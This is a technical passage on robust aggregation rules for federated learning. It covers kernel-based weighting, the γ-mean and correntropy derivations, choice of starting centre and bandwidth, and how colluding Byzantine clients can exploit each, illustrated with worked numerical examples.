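| TQ | 1 up to $\tau$, then 0 | $d$ up to $\tau$, then 0 | $f$, from which $\tau$ follows | (1.00, 0.20) |
| Gaussian kernel | $\exp(-d^2/2h^2)$ | Rises up to $d=h$, then falls towards 0 | $h$ | (1.00, 0.20) |

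### What a redescending rule gains and risks

TQ and the Gaussian kernel are *redescending* rules, under which an update's pull falls to zero as the update moves far from the centre. Under the Gaussian kernel the pull peaks at $0.61h$, when the update is one bandwidth from the centre, and falls to $0.27h$ at $2h$ and $0.03h$ at $3h$. A loud attack, whose updates lie far from the centre, therefore has practically no effect. Under the Huber rule the same attack keeps a pull of $\tau$ in every round, which is why the Huber result in the table misses the honest mean by about 0.075.

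Redescending rules have less of an advantage against an attacker who knows the scale, because the attacker can stay close enough to keep its influence. In the example, an attacker just inside the TQ cut-off of 0.3 also shifts the aggregate by 0.075, so TQ is no better than Huber. Under the Gaussian kernel, the attacker has the most effect at a distance of $h$, where it shifts the aggregate by about 0.05.

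With TQ or the Gaussian kernel, the result can also depend on where the server starts its search. Their losses flatten out at a distance, so a search that starts in the wrong place can get stuck there. The Huber loss is convex, so the server reaches the same minimum from any starting point. Suppose the server runs TQ with a fixed cut-off of 0.3 and starts from the plain average, (−1.0, −0.2). No update lies within 0.3 of that point, so every weight is zero, the centre never moves, and the server returns the plain average, which is what the attacker wanted. The formula of Wang and colleagues prevents this by including the distance between $v$ and the median. From the same start, it gives a cut-off of 4.1, which admits the honest updates about 2 away but excludes the attacker's update 8.2 away.

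Choosing the solution with the largest sum of kernel weights can also fail. If 12 honest clients are each at distance $h$ from their common mean, and 8 colluders all send the same distant vector, the sum is $12 \times 0.61 = 7.3$ at the honest mean and 8 at the colluders' vector. The rule would therefore choose the colluders' vector, although they are a minority. Starting from a robust estimate, such as the coordinate-wise median, makes this less likely. So does a wider kernel: if $h$ is twice the honest clients' distance from their mean, the sum at the honest mean rises to 10.6.

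The choice of scale matters more for kernel weights than for Huber. A bandwidth that is far too small puts nearly all the weight on the one update nearest the centre and loses the other clients' work, whereas a Huber threshold that is far too small gives the geometric median, which is still a reasonable rule. The other risk is to honest clients with unusual data, because a redescending rule may remove their influence entirely, while Huber keeps a limited influence for them at any distance.

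### Weights from other evidence

A server with some trustworthy data of its own can judge updates by more than their distance from the rest. FLTrust, which Cao and colleagues proposed in 2021, is the best-known rule of this type. Gangwal, Conti and Pauselli (2025), in *KeTS*, describe how it works. The server trains on a small clean dataset in each round to produce its own update $g_0$, and gives client $i$ the weight $c_i = \max(0, \cos(u_i, g_0))$, where the cosine measures how far the two vectors point in the same direction. It also rescales every client update to the length of $g_0$, so that the aggregate is

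$$\frac{\sum_i c_i\, \dfrac{\lVert g_0\rVert}{\lVert u_i\rVert}\, u_i}{\sum_i c_i}.$$

In the five-client example the attacker's update points away from any reasonable $g_0$ and gets no weight.

Clean data can protect a model even when most clients are Byzantine. Zuo, Fan and colleagues (2025) explain in *H+* that defences relying only on the updates need an honest majority, whereas a trusted reference lets the server identify the honest group. But the reference has to resemble the clients' data. Gangwal and colleagues found FLTrust consistent but mediocre under strongly non-IID data, because a small clean dataset can differ widely from what the clients hold. Zuo and colleagues add that the cosine between two vectors tends towards zero in high dimensions, which makes honest clients harder to recognise when the model is large.

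Their own method, H+, compares short pieces of the vectors instead. The server draws $r$ coordinates at random, scores each client by how closely its values match the reference on those coordinates, and keeps the $N$ best. It repeats this $K$ times and averages the updates only from clients that were kept every time. Without clean data, the reference is the output of another robust rule, such as the geometric median or MCA. H+ is then an extra filter applied after that rule, and it has the usual need for an honest majority. The operator also has to choose $N$, in effect guessing how many clients are honest.

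The method in *Bayesian Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* estimates the probability that each client is honest. It starts from an ideal that is too expensive to compute: among all subsets of $n-f$ updates, find the one whose members lie closest to their own mean. For 100 clients with 20 malicious there are about $5\times10^{20}$ subsets. The method replaces the yes-or-no choice with a probability $q_i$ for each client and repeats the following steps until nothing changes:

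1. Estimate the malicious share as $\varepsilon = 1 - \frac1n\sum_i q_i$.
2. Compute $p_i$, the value of a Gaussian density with variance $\sigma^2$ at the client's distance $d_i$ from the centre, and set $q_i = \left(1 + \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\cdot\frac{1}{p_i}\right)^{-1}$.
3. Recompute the centre as the average of the updates weighted by $q_i$, and $\sigma^2$ as the average of $d_i^2$ with the same weights.

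This rule still weights updates by distance, so it is closely related to the Gaussian kernel. The weight $q_i$ falls off in proportion to $\exp(-d_i^2/2\sigma^2)$ far from the centre, but can level off near 1 close to it. The rule is attractive because the server learns both the width and the malicious share from the updates, and can relearn them in every round.

The published algorithm starts with every $q_i$ equal to 1, which makes $\varepsilon$ zero and keeps every $q_i$ at 1 from then on, so an implementation must use lower starting values. The result also depends on the units of the updates, because the density $p_i$ contains the factor $1/\sqrt{2\pi\sigma^2}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the weight falls to one half at $2.4\sigma$ if $\sigma$ is 0.1, but at $0.97\sigma$ if $\sigma$ is 1. Rescaling the updates therefore changes how many clients the method excludes, which makes their scale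 a hidden setting.

*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues, 2026) proposes FedLAW, a method that trains the aggregation weights along with the model. It minimises the weighted sum of the clients' losses, $\sum_i w_i f_i(\theta)$, over the model parameters $\theta$ and the weights. The weights must add up to 1, none may exceed a cap $t$, and at most $s$ may differ from zero. Without the cap, minimising over the weights would put all the weight on the client with the lowest loss.

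Each training step takes two exchanges. The clients first send gradients for the current model, and the server uses the old weights to compute a trial model. The clients then return their losses and gradients for the trial model. The server raises the weight of a client whose first gradient agrees with the weighted average of the new ones and lowers it in proportion to the reported loss. Finally, it keeps the $s$ largest weights, adjusts them to satisfy the constraints, and updates the model. Parsa and colleagues argue that faster convergence can make up for the extra exchange.

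FedLAW is presented as an alternative to defences that remove suspicious clients and weight all the others equally. Kernel rules already vary the weights continuously, so FedLAW differs from them mainly in using losses and carrying its weights over from round to round. Clients report those losses themselves, however, and a Byzantine client can claim a loss of zero. The proof of resilience allows for false losses but assumes that no Byzantine gradient is longer than the longest honest one, which the server has to enforce by clipping. The operator must also choose $s$ and $t$. Setting $s = n-f$ and $t = 1/(n-f)$ excludes exactly $f$ clients and weights the rest equally.

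### Two other uses of density estimation

Density estimation finds where data points are most concentrated, often with a Gaussian kernel. Two defences use it, or are described as using it, for something other than weighting updates by distance. They are easy to confuse with the kernel rules because the vocabulary is similar.

KeTS, short for Kernel-based Trust Segmentation, compares each client with its own past. Every client starts with a trust score of 1. In each round Gangwal and colleagues compute a penalty from its current and previous updates,

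$$P = \left(1 - \cos(u^t, u^{t-1})\right) + \lVert u^t - u^{t-1}\rVert,$$

and subtract $0.1P$ from the score. If the cosine is negative, the score drops to zero and the client is out for good. The kernel comes in only afterwards. The server places a small bump on each trust score, adds the bumps into a smooth curve, and takes the last dip in the curve before 1 as the boundary between malicious and honest clients. It then averages the updates of the clients above the boundary with FedAvg.

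An honest hospital with unusual patients can do well under KeTS because the server never compares it with other hospitals. However, an attacker can easily fake consistency by sending the same harmful vector in every round, which gives it a penalty of zero and preserves its full score. Gangwal and colleagues acknowledge that sign-flipping and label-flipping can look benign because they produce consistent updates, and suggest adding a second defence behind KeTS or a comparison with the previous global update. Trust scores also never recover. An honest client with a cosine of 0.9 and a distance of 0.1 between successive updates loses 0.02 per round, which would exclude it after 50 rounds.

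For each parameter separately, FedRDF aims to return the client value where the values are densest. Mármol Campos and colleagues sort the values, apply a Fourier transform, which expresses a sequence as a sum of waves, and select the value at the position where the transform is largest. They say the transform gives the density of the values, but the transform of a sorted list is not itself a density. Its entry at frequency zero, for example, is the sum of the values. Anyone implementing the rule would need to clarify this step.

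FedRDF also switches to FedAvg when it detects no attack. To detect one, the server uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to check whether a subset of the clients' values and the remainder have different distributions. If the server draws the subset at random, though, attackers are as likely to fall into it as into the remainder, so it is unclear why an attack should make the two differ. Returning to plain averaging when there is no attack is still attractive, and a kernel rule does something similar gradually, since its result approaches the mean when all updates lie well within the bandwidth.

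### When to choose kernel weights

Kernel weights make the most sense when the operator does not know how many clients are Byzantine. Krum, the trimmed mean and TQ all take this number, $f$, as an input, whereas a kernel rule takes a distance scale, which the server can estimate from the updates. A kernel rule still needs an honest majority.

The case for kernel weights is also stronger when no trusted data exist. A server with a clean dataset that resembles the clients' data can judge updates on better evidence than distance. It may even withstand a Byzantine majority, which no kernel rule can do using the updates alone. But the members of a consortium of hospitals or banks may be using federated learning to avoid gathering such a dataset.

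The coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and Huber with the threshold of Zhao and colleagues also meet both of these conditions. Unlike them, the Gaussian kernel excludes updates softly, so a distant update loses practically all its influence and one at a doubtful distance keeps part of it. Under TQ, by contrast, a tiny change in an update can switch its weight between 1 and 0. Huber is the better choice if every honest client should keep some influence however unusual its data, though it introduces a small bias when attackers send extreme updates. The Bayesian method is the closest alternative to the Gaussian kernel and suits an operator who would rather have the server learn the width as well.

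All of this assumes a suitable bandwidth. Wang and colleagues found that MCA did poorly against several conspicuous attacks that a redescending rule should be able to ignore, and they attributed this to a bandwidth that did not adapt to the updates.

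## Computing the kernel weights and the aggregate

The server computes the aggregate of a Gaussian kernel rule by starting from a guess for the centre and improving it pass by pass. For a given bandwidth $h$, the procedure is:

1. Collect the client updates $u_1, \dots, u_n$ and reject any that contain infinite or undefined numbers.
2. Choose a starting centre $c$, such as the coordinate-wise median.
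3. Compute each update's distance from the centre, $d_i = \lVert u_i - c\rVert$.
4. Compute the kernel weights $k_i = \exp(-d_i^2/2h^2)$.
5. Normalise them so that they add up to one: $w_i = k_i / \sum_j k_j$.
6. Move the centre to the weighted average, $c \leftarrow \sum_i w_i u_i$.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 until the centre moves by less than a small fraction of $h$, or until the number of passes reaches a limit. The final centre is the aggregate.

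The check in step 1 is necessary even though a remote update gets a weight of zero. In computer arithmetic, zero times infinity is undefined, so a single infinite coordinate would ruin that parameter of the shared model.

Suppose that nine clients train a model with one parameter. The five honest clients send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, so the honest mean is 1.0. Three Byzantine clients send 6 and a fourth sends 30. The plain average is 5.89 and the median is 1.2. With $h = 0.5$ and the median as the starting centre, the first pass gives these weights:

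| Update | Distance from 1.2 | Kernel weight | Share of the aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.726 | 16.3% |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.835 | 18.7% |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.923 | 20.7% |
| 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.980 | 22.0% |
| 1.2 | 0 | 1 | 22.4% |
| 6 (three clients) | 4.8 | About $10^{-20}$ | Practically none |
| 30 | 28.8 | About $10^{-720}$ | None |

The weighted average is 1.016. A second pass brings it to 1.001, and further passes converge on 1.0.

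A computer rounds $10^{-720}$ to zero, which does no harm here. But if the starting centre is far from every update, all the weights round to zero and step 5 divides by zero. In single-precision arithmetic, this happens when every update is more than about 14 bandwidths away. The usual remedy is to subtract the smallest squared distance before taking exponentials:

$$w_i = \frac{\exp\left(-(d_i^2 - d_{\min}^2)/2h^2\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(-(d_j^2 - d_{\min}^2)/2h^2\right)}.$$

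The normalised weights stay the same, and the nearest update always gets a numerator of 1. But this hides the problem, because a server with a bad starting centre will now return something close to the nearest update without warning, so $d_{\min}/h$ is worth logging in every round. In Zuo and colleagues' sign-flipping tests, MCA scored exactly 10.00% on CIFAR-10, which is what a model gets by giving every image the same label. An undefined aggregate could explain this score, but so could a bad starting centre or bandwidth.

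Step 5 can also account for how much data each client holds. *FedTether* (Al-Masri, 2026), a defence for small networked devices, multiplies each client's distance-based weight by its reported number of examples. This restores the weakness of FedAvg on a smaller scale. If the client that sent 1.2 were Byzantine and claimed 9,600 examples while the others held 100 each, the first pass would return 1.19 instead of 1.016. The kernel limits how far away such a client can be and still have influence, but not its influence within that range.

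### Which vector and which distance

The procedure works for gradients, momentum vectors and parameter changes, as long as all clients send the same kind. If clients send whole models, the server can subtract the current parameters $w_t$ from each or leave them in. The distances are the same either way, provided the server does the same to the starting centre.

Some networks also store values that gradient descent does not adjust, such as the running means and variances that batch normalisation layers keep of their inputs. These statistics can be much larger than the changes in the trained parameters and may then dominate the distance. Al-Masri used group normalisation, which keeps no running statistics, because averaging them across clients with non-IID data corrupts them. If a model uses batch normalisation, the server should leave the running statistics out of the distance and aggregate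 them separately.

The server must also decide whether to compute one distance for the whole update or one for each layer. The squared distance for the whole update is the sum of the squared distances for the layers, so layers that vary a lot can hide an attack on one that varies little. Suppose that honest updates typically lie at a distance of 3 from the centre in a large layer and 0.3 in a small one. An attacker behaves normally in the large layer but sends a vector 1.5 from the centre in the small one, five times the usual distance. Its total distance is 3.35, against 3.01 for an honest client. With $h=3$, its weight is 0.54, compared with 0.60 for an honest client.

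If the server runs the procedure separately for each layer, with $h = 0.3$ in the small layer, the attacker's weight there falls to about 0.000004. The server then needs a separate centre and bandwidth for every layer. The aggregate may also combine layers from different sets of clients, although the layers of a network are trained to work together.

A compromise is to divide each layer's distance by its typical value $s_\ell$ before adding them up:

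$$d_i^2 = \sum_\ell \frac{d_{i\ell}^2}{s_\ell^2}.$$

Each client then has one weight for its whole update, and no layer dominates because of its size. In the example, the squared distance is 2 for an honest client and 26 for the attacker. With $h^2=2$ on this scale, their weights are 0.61 and 0.0015. The server has to estimate each $s_\ell$ robustly, because an attacker that can inflate one of them can hide malicious changes in that layer.

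### Deriving the rule from the γ-divergence

Li and colleagues derived the kernel weights by changing how a statistical model is fitted to the updates. Maximum likelihood chooses the model density $f$ that maximises the sum of $\log f(u_i)$. The logarithm of a tiny density is a large negative number, so one remote update can dominate the sum. Replacing the logarithm with a small positive power of the density avoids this, because that power is close to zero when the density is tiny.

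The γ-divergence is a measure of the difference between two densities that uses such a power. If $g$ is the actual density of the updates, then

$$D_\gamma(g, f) = \frac{\lVert g\rVert_{\gamma+1}}{\gamma(\gamma+1)}\left\{1 - \int \left(\frac{f(x)}{\lVert f\rVert_{\gamma+1}}\right)^{\gamma} \frac{g(x)}{\lVert g\rVert_{\gamma+1}}\, dx\right\}, \qquad \lVert f\rVert_{\gamma+1} = \left(\int f(x)^{\gamma+1} dx\right)^{\frac{1}{\gamma+1}}.$$

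As $\gamma$ approaches zero, it becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which maximum likelihood minimises and which leads back to the plain mean.

Only the integral depends on $f$. The server does not know $g$, but it has $n$ updates drawn from it, so it replaces the integral with an average and chooses the $f$ that maximises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \left(\frac{f(u_i)}{\lVert f\rVert_{\gamma+1}}\right)^{\gamma}.$$

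Li and colleagues assume that most Byzantine updates fall where $f^\gamma$ is small and so contribute little to this sum. This is true of loud attacks but not of stealthy ones, so the γ-mean in effect defends only against loud attacks.

For $f$, Li and colleagues use a Gaussian density with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. It is only a working model, and the method does not require the updates to be truly Gaussian. Substituting it and dropping the constants leaves

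$$\max_{\mu, \Sigma}\; |\Sigma|^{-\frac{\gamma}{2(\gamma+1)}} \sum_{i=1}^n k_i, \qquad k_i = \exp\left(-\frac{\gamma}{2}(u_i - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (u_i - \mu)\right).$$

At a maximum the derivatives with respect to $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are zero, which gives the stationary equations:

$$\mu = \frac{\sum_i k_i u_i}{\sum_i k_i}, \qquad \Sigma = (\gamma+1)\, \frac{\sum_i k_i (u_i - \mu)(u_i-\mu)^\top}{\sum_i k_i}.$$

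The equation for $\mu$ is the weighted average in step 6. The weights favour updates near the centre, which shrinks the estimated covariance of Gaussian data by a factor of $\gamma + 1$. The equation for $\Sigma$ multiplies by $\gamma + 1$ to correct for this.

The full γ-mean alternates between the two equations. It measures distances relative to the estimated spread, so multiplying every update by ten does not change the weights. However, it is hard to use on neural networks. For a model with 80,000 parameters, $\Sigma$ has 6.4 billion entries, and with only 20 clients its estimate has no inverse. When there are too few clients for a stable inverse, Li and colleagues keep only the diagonal of $\Sigma$, one variance per parameter.

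The full objective also has no maximum. If $\mu$ equals one of the updates and $\Sigma$ shrinks towards zero, the sum stays at 1 or more while the factor in front of it grows without limit. Colluding clients can exploit this by sending identical updates. These have zero spread, so if the centre reaches them, the estimate of $\Sigma$ shrinks towards zero. An implementation therefore needs a robust starting centre and a lower bound on the variances.

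The simple γ-mean assumes that all parameters have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and are uncorrelated. Li and colleagues merge $\sigma^2$ into $\gamma$, so that

$$k_i = \exp\left(-\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert u_i - \mu\rVert^2\right).$$

This is the Gaussian kernel with $h = 1/\sqrt{\gamma}$, so $h = 0.5$ in the nine-client example corresponds to $\gamma = 4$. Li and colleagues recommend this version for very large models because it is numerically more stable. But because $\gamma$ now includes the variance, its effect depends on the size of the updates, and a value that suits the first rounds may be wrong later, when the updates are smaller.

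In simulations with 200 clients, the two versions had almost the same error with 100 or more parameters. The simulations drew every parameter independently from the same distribution, as the simple version assumes. Layers in real models differ in scale, so the full version, or at least the scaling by layer, may matter more in practice.

### Deriving the rule from correntropy

Luan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Federated Learning*, reached the same weights from signal processing. Correntropy measures the similarity of two random quantities by the average value of a kernel applied to their difference. MCA chooses the centre that is most similar to the updates in this sense. As Wang and colleagues write its objective, the centre maximises a sum of Gaussian kernels:

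$$J(c) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert u_i - c\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

Setting the gradient to zero gives

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_i k_i\,(u_i - c) = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad c = \frac{\sum_i k_i u_i}{\sum_i k_i}.$$

The simple γ-mean fixes the covariance, so the factor with $|\Sigma|$ is constant and the objective is $\sum_i \exp(-\gamma\lVert u_i-\mu\rVert^2/2)$. Setting $\gamma = 1/\sigma^2$ gives the objective of MCA, so the two rules are the same, and MCA's $\sigma$ is the bandwidth $h$. Any difference in their performance in the same experiment must come from the bandwidth, the starting centre, the number of passes or another implementation detail.

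Luan and colleagues point out that correntropy contains all the even-order moments of the parameters, and credit this with helping to keep attackers from interfering. The moments come from expanding the kernel as a series:

$$\exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{2\sigma^2}\right) = 1 - \frac{d^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{d^4}{8\sigma^4} - \dots$$

When all distances are small compared with $\sigma$, the first two terms dominate, and maximising $J$ amounts to minimising the sum of squared distances, which gives the plain mean. The higher terms flatten the curve for distant updates. The moments describe the kernel's shape in another way, so they give MCA no information that the γ-mean lacks.

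Luan and colleagues claim that the fixed-point iteration within a round converges linearly, meaning that each pass shrinks the remaining error by a roughly constant factor. They also claim that training converges linearly to a neighbourhood of the best model. Wang and colleagues note that the analysis relies on a strongly convex loss, which is bowl-shaped with a single minimum. Neural networks do not have such a loss, so the training guarantee does not apply to them. Wang and colleagues add that the analysis does not establish whether MCA suits non-IID data, although Luan and colleagues did test it on such data.

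### The iteration as a climb

Statisticians know the iteration as *mean-shift*, a method for finding the places where data points are most concentrated. If the server puts a small Gaussian bump on each update and adds them up, it gets a kernel density estimate,

$$\hat g(c) = \frac{1}{n\,(2\pi h^2)^{p/2}}\sum_{i=1}^n \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert u_i-c\rVert^2}{2h^2}\right),$$

where $p$ is the number of parameters. Apart from the constant in front, this is $J(c)$. If $m(c)$ is the weighted average computed from the centre $c$, differentiating gives

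$$m(c) - c = h^2\, \nabla \log \hat g(c).$$

Each pass therefore moves the centre uphill on the density estimate. The moves are long where the density is low and short near a peak, so the server does not have to set a step size.

For related algorithms in signal processing, *Convergence of a fixed-point algorithm under maximum correntropy criterion* gives a sufficient condition for convergence. In aggregation, a short argument shows that a pass can never lower $J$. The exponential function is convex, so for any new centre $c'$

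$$J(c') \ge J(c) + \sum_i k_i\, \frac{\lVert u_i-c\rVert^2 - \lVert u_i-c'\rVert^2}{2h^2},$$

where the $k_i$ are the weights at the old centre. The weighted average is the $c'$ with the smallest weighted sum of squared distances, and substituting it gives

$$J(c') - J(c) \;\ge\; \frac{\lVert c'-c\rVert^2}{2h^2}\sum_i k_i .$$

Every move thus raises the objective, which cannot exceed $n$.

Near a peak, each pass multiplies the remaining error along any direction by the kernel-weighted variance of the updates in that direction, divided by $h^2$. Convergence is therefore faster when the updates are more concentrated. At the honest peak of the nine-client example, the weighted variance is 0.0194 and $h^2$ is 0.25, so the factor is 0.078 and each pass removes about 92% of the error.

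### Why the starting centre matters

The climb ends at a peak of $J$, which may not be the highest one. With $h=0.5$, the nine updates produce three peaks. The honest updates form one at 1.0, where $J$ is 4.81, the three colluders form another at 6, where $J$ is 3, and the lone update at 30 forms the third, where $J$ is 1. A starting centre below about 3.57 leads to the honest peak, one between 3.57 and about 18 leads to the colluders' peak, and a higher one leads to the peak at 30.

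Starting the iteration from the plain average of 5.89 lets the colluders determine the aggregate. The average is 0.11 from the colluders and 4.69 from the nearest honest update, so the colluders get almost all the weight and the first pass returns 6.00. Further passes change nothing because the iteration has converged. A proof of fast convergence doesn't guarantee that the result is close to the honest updates.

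The attack depends on the update at 30, even though that update has no weight in the result. Without it, the other eight updates average 2.875, which is on the honest side of the boundary, and the first pass returns 1.12. The fourth attacker only has to pull the starting point towards the other three attackers, and any value above about 9 would be enough. The attack resembles the division of labour that Baruch and colleagues suggested, and a kernel rule that starts from the mean is vulnerable to both parts of it at once.

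This also affects how to interpret tests of the starting point. Wang and colleagues ran TQ on 19 two-dimensional updates, with ten honest ones scattered around (0, 0) and nine Byzantine ones clustered tightly around (10, 10). TQ reached the honest mean whether it started there or at the mean of all the updates. But when the attackers form a single group and honest clients are the majority, the overall mean is always closer to the honest mean than to the attackers' mean. The test did not include a further attacker to pull the starting point away from the honest mean.

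The server could instead run the iteration from several starting centres and keep the peak with the highest $J$. That works here, since $J$ is 4.81 at the honest peak and 3 at the colluders' peak, but a narrow kernel again favours colluders who send identical vectors. With $h=0.1$, $J$ is 2.48 at the honest mean and still 3 at the colluders' peak.

A better check is how many clients effectively contribute to the aggregate. A common measure is $1/\sum_i w_i^2$, which equals $m$ when $m$ clients share the weight equally. In the example, it is 4.9 after the first pass starting from the median and 3.0 after the first pass starting from the mean. A value below half the number of clients means that the centre is in the wrong place or the bandwidth is too narrow for the spread of honest updates. The server should not then apply the aggregate without further checks.

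### Medians, the previous aggregate and zero

With one parameter and an odd number of clients, the coordinate-wise and geometric medians are the same. The table shows the results of starting from this median and from other centres in the nine-client example.

| Starting centre | Value | After one pass | After full iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.89 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| Median | 1.20 | 1.016 | 1.00 |
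| Previous aggregate, close to the honest mean | 1.05 | 1.004 | 1.00 |
| Previous aggregate, out of date | 4.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| Zero (no change to the model) | 0 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

Four attackers out of nine can push the median as far as 1.2, the largest honest value, but no further. In models with many parameters, the coordinate-wise median can be off by a similar amount in every coordinate. The geometric median does not treat coordinates separately, but it takes several passes to compute. Its objective is convex, so colluding attackers cannot create a separate local optimum where the computation gets stuck.

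Wang and colleagues list the same worst-case guarantee for both medians, called *(f, κ)-robustness*, which means that with $f$ Byzantine clients the squared error is at most $\kappa$ times the variance of the honest updates. The square root of $\kappa$ is $2(1-\delta)/(1-2\delta)$, where $\delta = f/n$. This factor multiplies the root-mean-square distance $r$ of the honest updates from their mean, whereas in the classical bound for the geometric median it multiplies the distance of the farthest one. The starting centre is therefore at most $2.7r$ from the honest mean when 20% of the clients are Byzantine, and at most $10r$ when four out of nine are, a distance at which it could easily be on the wrong side of a boundary.

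The error from an ordinary loud attack is much smaller. Suppose that there are many clients and many parameters, that honest updates are normally distributed and equally spread in all directions, and that the colluders send one vector that is extremely far away in every coordinate. The coordinate-wise median then lies $zr$ from the honest mean, where $\Phi(z) = 1/(2(1-\delta))$ and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The geometric median moves until the honest pulls balance those of the colluders, at a distance $t$ for which

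$$\frac{t}{\sqrt{t^2+r^2}} = \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}.$$

With 20% Byzantine clients, the errors are $0.32r$ for the coordinate-wise median and $0.26r$ for the geometric median. With four Byzantine clients out of nine, they are $1.28r$ and $1.33r$. The difference is usually too small to justify the extra computation the geometric median needs, so the coordinate-wise median is a sensible default.

Starting from the previous round's aggregate takes no extra computation, and attackers cannot influence that starting point with their current updates. It suits momentum vectors best, since these change slowly from round to round. But it can go out of date when training changes direction or the updates shrink quickly, as in the row that starts from 4.00. It also carries errors forward. If the colluders pulled the aggregate to their peak in one round, the next round would start there, and they could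 keep the aggregate there by sending the same vector again. Starting from the median avoids this because it is computed only from the current round's updates.

Attackers cannot move a starting point of zero, and it works reasonably well when honest updates are short compared with the bandwidth. However, attackers using weak inner product manipulation send a small reversed copy of the honest mean, which lies closer to zero than the honest updates do, so they would get the largest weights in the first pass.

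### One pass or several

In FedTether, Al-Masri takes the coordinate-wise median as the centre, computes the weights once and averages once. Full iteration, as in the γ-mean and MCA, removes more of the error in the starting centre. For the loud attack in the nine-client example, it improves the result only slightly, from 1.016 to 1.000.

One pass is less adequate when the bandwidth is narrow. With $h=0.1$, the first pass from the median only reaches 1.15, and each pass near the peak multiplies the remaining error by a factor of 0.92, so the centre takes dozens of passes to settle. One pass works better for large models if honest updates spread evenly over $p$ parameters, because the variance in any one direction is then about $r^2/p$ and the factor is about $r^2/(p h^2)$. With 80,000 parameters and $h=r$, one pass removes almost all the error. Real updates often vary mostly along a few directions,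 which makes the factor larger.

Iteration can make the aggregate worse when the attack is stealthy. Suppose the four Byzantine clients all send 1.8 instead. The median is still 1.2, and the honest and Byzantine updates now form a single peak. The first pass gives 1.25, but full iteration gives 1.33, close to the plain average of 1.36. Each pass moves the centre towards the colluders, so each colluder's weight rises from 0.49 to 0.65, while the weight of the honest update at 0.8 falls from 0.73 to 0.56. Iteration takes about ten passes to come within 0.001 of its final value, far more than in the loud attack.

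A single pass therefore keeps some of the median's protection and some of its error. It does not solve collusion, because the median it starts from is already off-centre, and Al-Masri leaves coordinated attacks that displace the median to future work. One experiment suggests that reweighting improves on the median alone. In the chest X-ray test of Li and colleagues, with one Byzantine client out of nine, the coordinate-wise median reached 56% accuracy and the simple γ-mean, starting from that median, reached 83%.

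Each pass computes one distance and one multiplication by a weight per client, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of clients times the number of parameters. Most servers can run two or three passes from the coordinate-wise median, which remove nearly all the starting error in the loud attack with $h=0.5$. If the centre is still moving noticeably after that, more passes may not improve it, because the bandwidth may be too narrow or a group of updates just outside the honest ones may be pulling the centre towards it.

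## Setting the bandwidth: robustness against accuracy

The weights depend on distance only through the ratio $d/h$, so the bandwidth $h$ sets the distance at which an update loses most of its weight. If $h$ is too large, poisoned updates still influence the aggregate, but reducing it too far also suppresses useful updates from honest clients.

### Too narrow and too wide

If $h$ is much larger than every distance, every weight $\exp(-d_i^2/2h^2)$ is close to 1 and the server returns the plain average. As $h$ shrinks, the normalised weight of every update except the nearest goes to zero, and the server returns approximately that one client's update.

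In the nine-client example, the honest updates range from 0.8 to 1.2, with a mean of 1.0. Three colluders each send 6, and a fourth attacker sends 30. The table shows the result of one aggregation pass starting from the median, 1.2, and the effective number of contributing clients, $1/\sum_i w_i^2$.

| Bandwidth $h$ | Aggregate after one pass | Effective number of clients |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.19 | 1.3 |
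| 0.1 | 1.15 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.016 | 4.9 |
| 1 | 1.004 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 1.17 | 5.3 |
| 5 | 2.37 | 7.7 |
| 50 | 5.47 | 9.0 |
| Unlimited (plain average) | 5.89 | 9 |

With $h=0.05$, the client that sent 1.2 gets 88% of the weight. With $h=5$, the three colluders share 27% of it, enough to more than double the step. Any bandwidth between 0.5 and 1 works well because every honest update is within 0.4 of the median and every attacker's update is at least 4.8 away. The effective number of clients doesn't show that the kernel is too wide, since 7.7 out of nine looks normal.

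### Where an attacker does the most damage

An attacker that knows $h$ can choose its distance. Seen from a fixed centre, the pull of an update at distance $d$ is

$$g(d) = d\,e^{-d^2/2h^2}, \qquad g'(d) = \left(1-\frac{d^2}{h^2}\right)e^{-d^2/2h^2}.$$

The derivative is zero at $d=h$, where the pull reaches its maximum of $h\,e^{-1/2} \approx 0.607h$. Beyond that distance, the attacker's update loses more in weight than it gains from being farther away. The maximum is proportional to $h$, so halving the bandwidth halves the strongest pull one attacker can exert.

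This seems to favour the narrowest kernel possible, but the server divides by the total weight, and a narrow kernel also takes weight away from honest clients. Suppose that the centre is exactly the honest mean and that all $n-f$ honest updates lie at distance $r$ from it in different directions, which is roughly what happens with many parameters. If $f$ colluders send the same vector at distance $d$, one pass shifts the aggregate by

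$$S(d) = \frac{f\,d\,k(d)}{(n-f)\,k(r) + f\,k(d)}, \qquad k(d) = e^{-d^2/2h^2}.$$

With 20% of the clients colluding, the largest shifts are:

| Bandwidth | Most damaging distance | Shift of the aggregate |
|---|---|---|
| $0.3r$ | $0.70r$ | $0.57r$ |
| $0.5r$ | $0.66r$ | $0.29r$ |
| $0.9r$ | $1.01r$ | $0.20r$ |
| $2r$ | $2.15r$ | $0.29r$ |
| $3r$ | $3.2r$ | $0.42r$ |
| $5r$ | $5.3r$ | $0.67r$ |

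The best bandwidth against an informed group is therefore slightly below the typical honest distance. No bandwidth can do better than $0.20r$, because colluders at distance $r$ get the same weight as honest clients whatever $h$ is. The bandwidth that limits them to this is $h = r\sqrt{1-f/n}$, which is $0.89r$ when 20% of the clients collude and $0.77r$ when 40% do.

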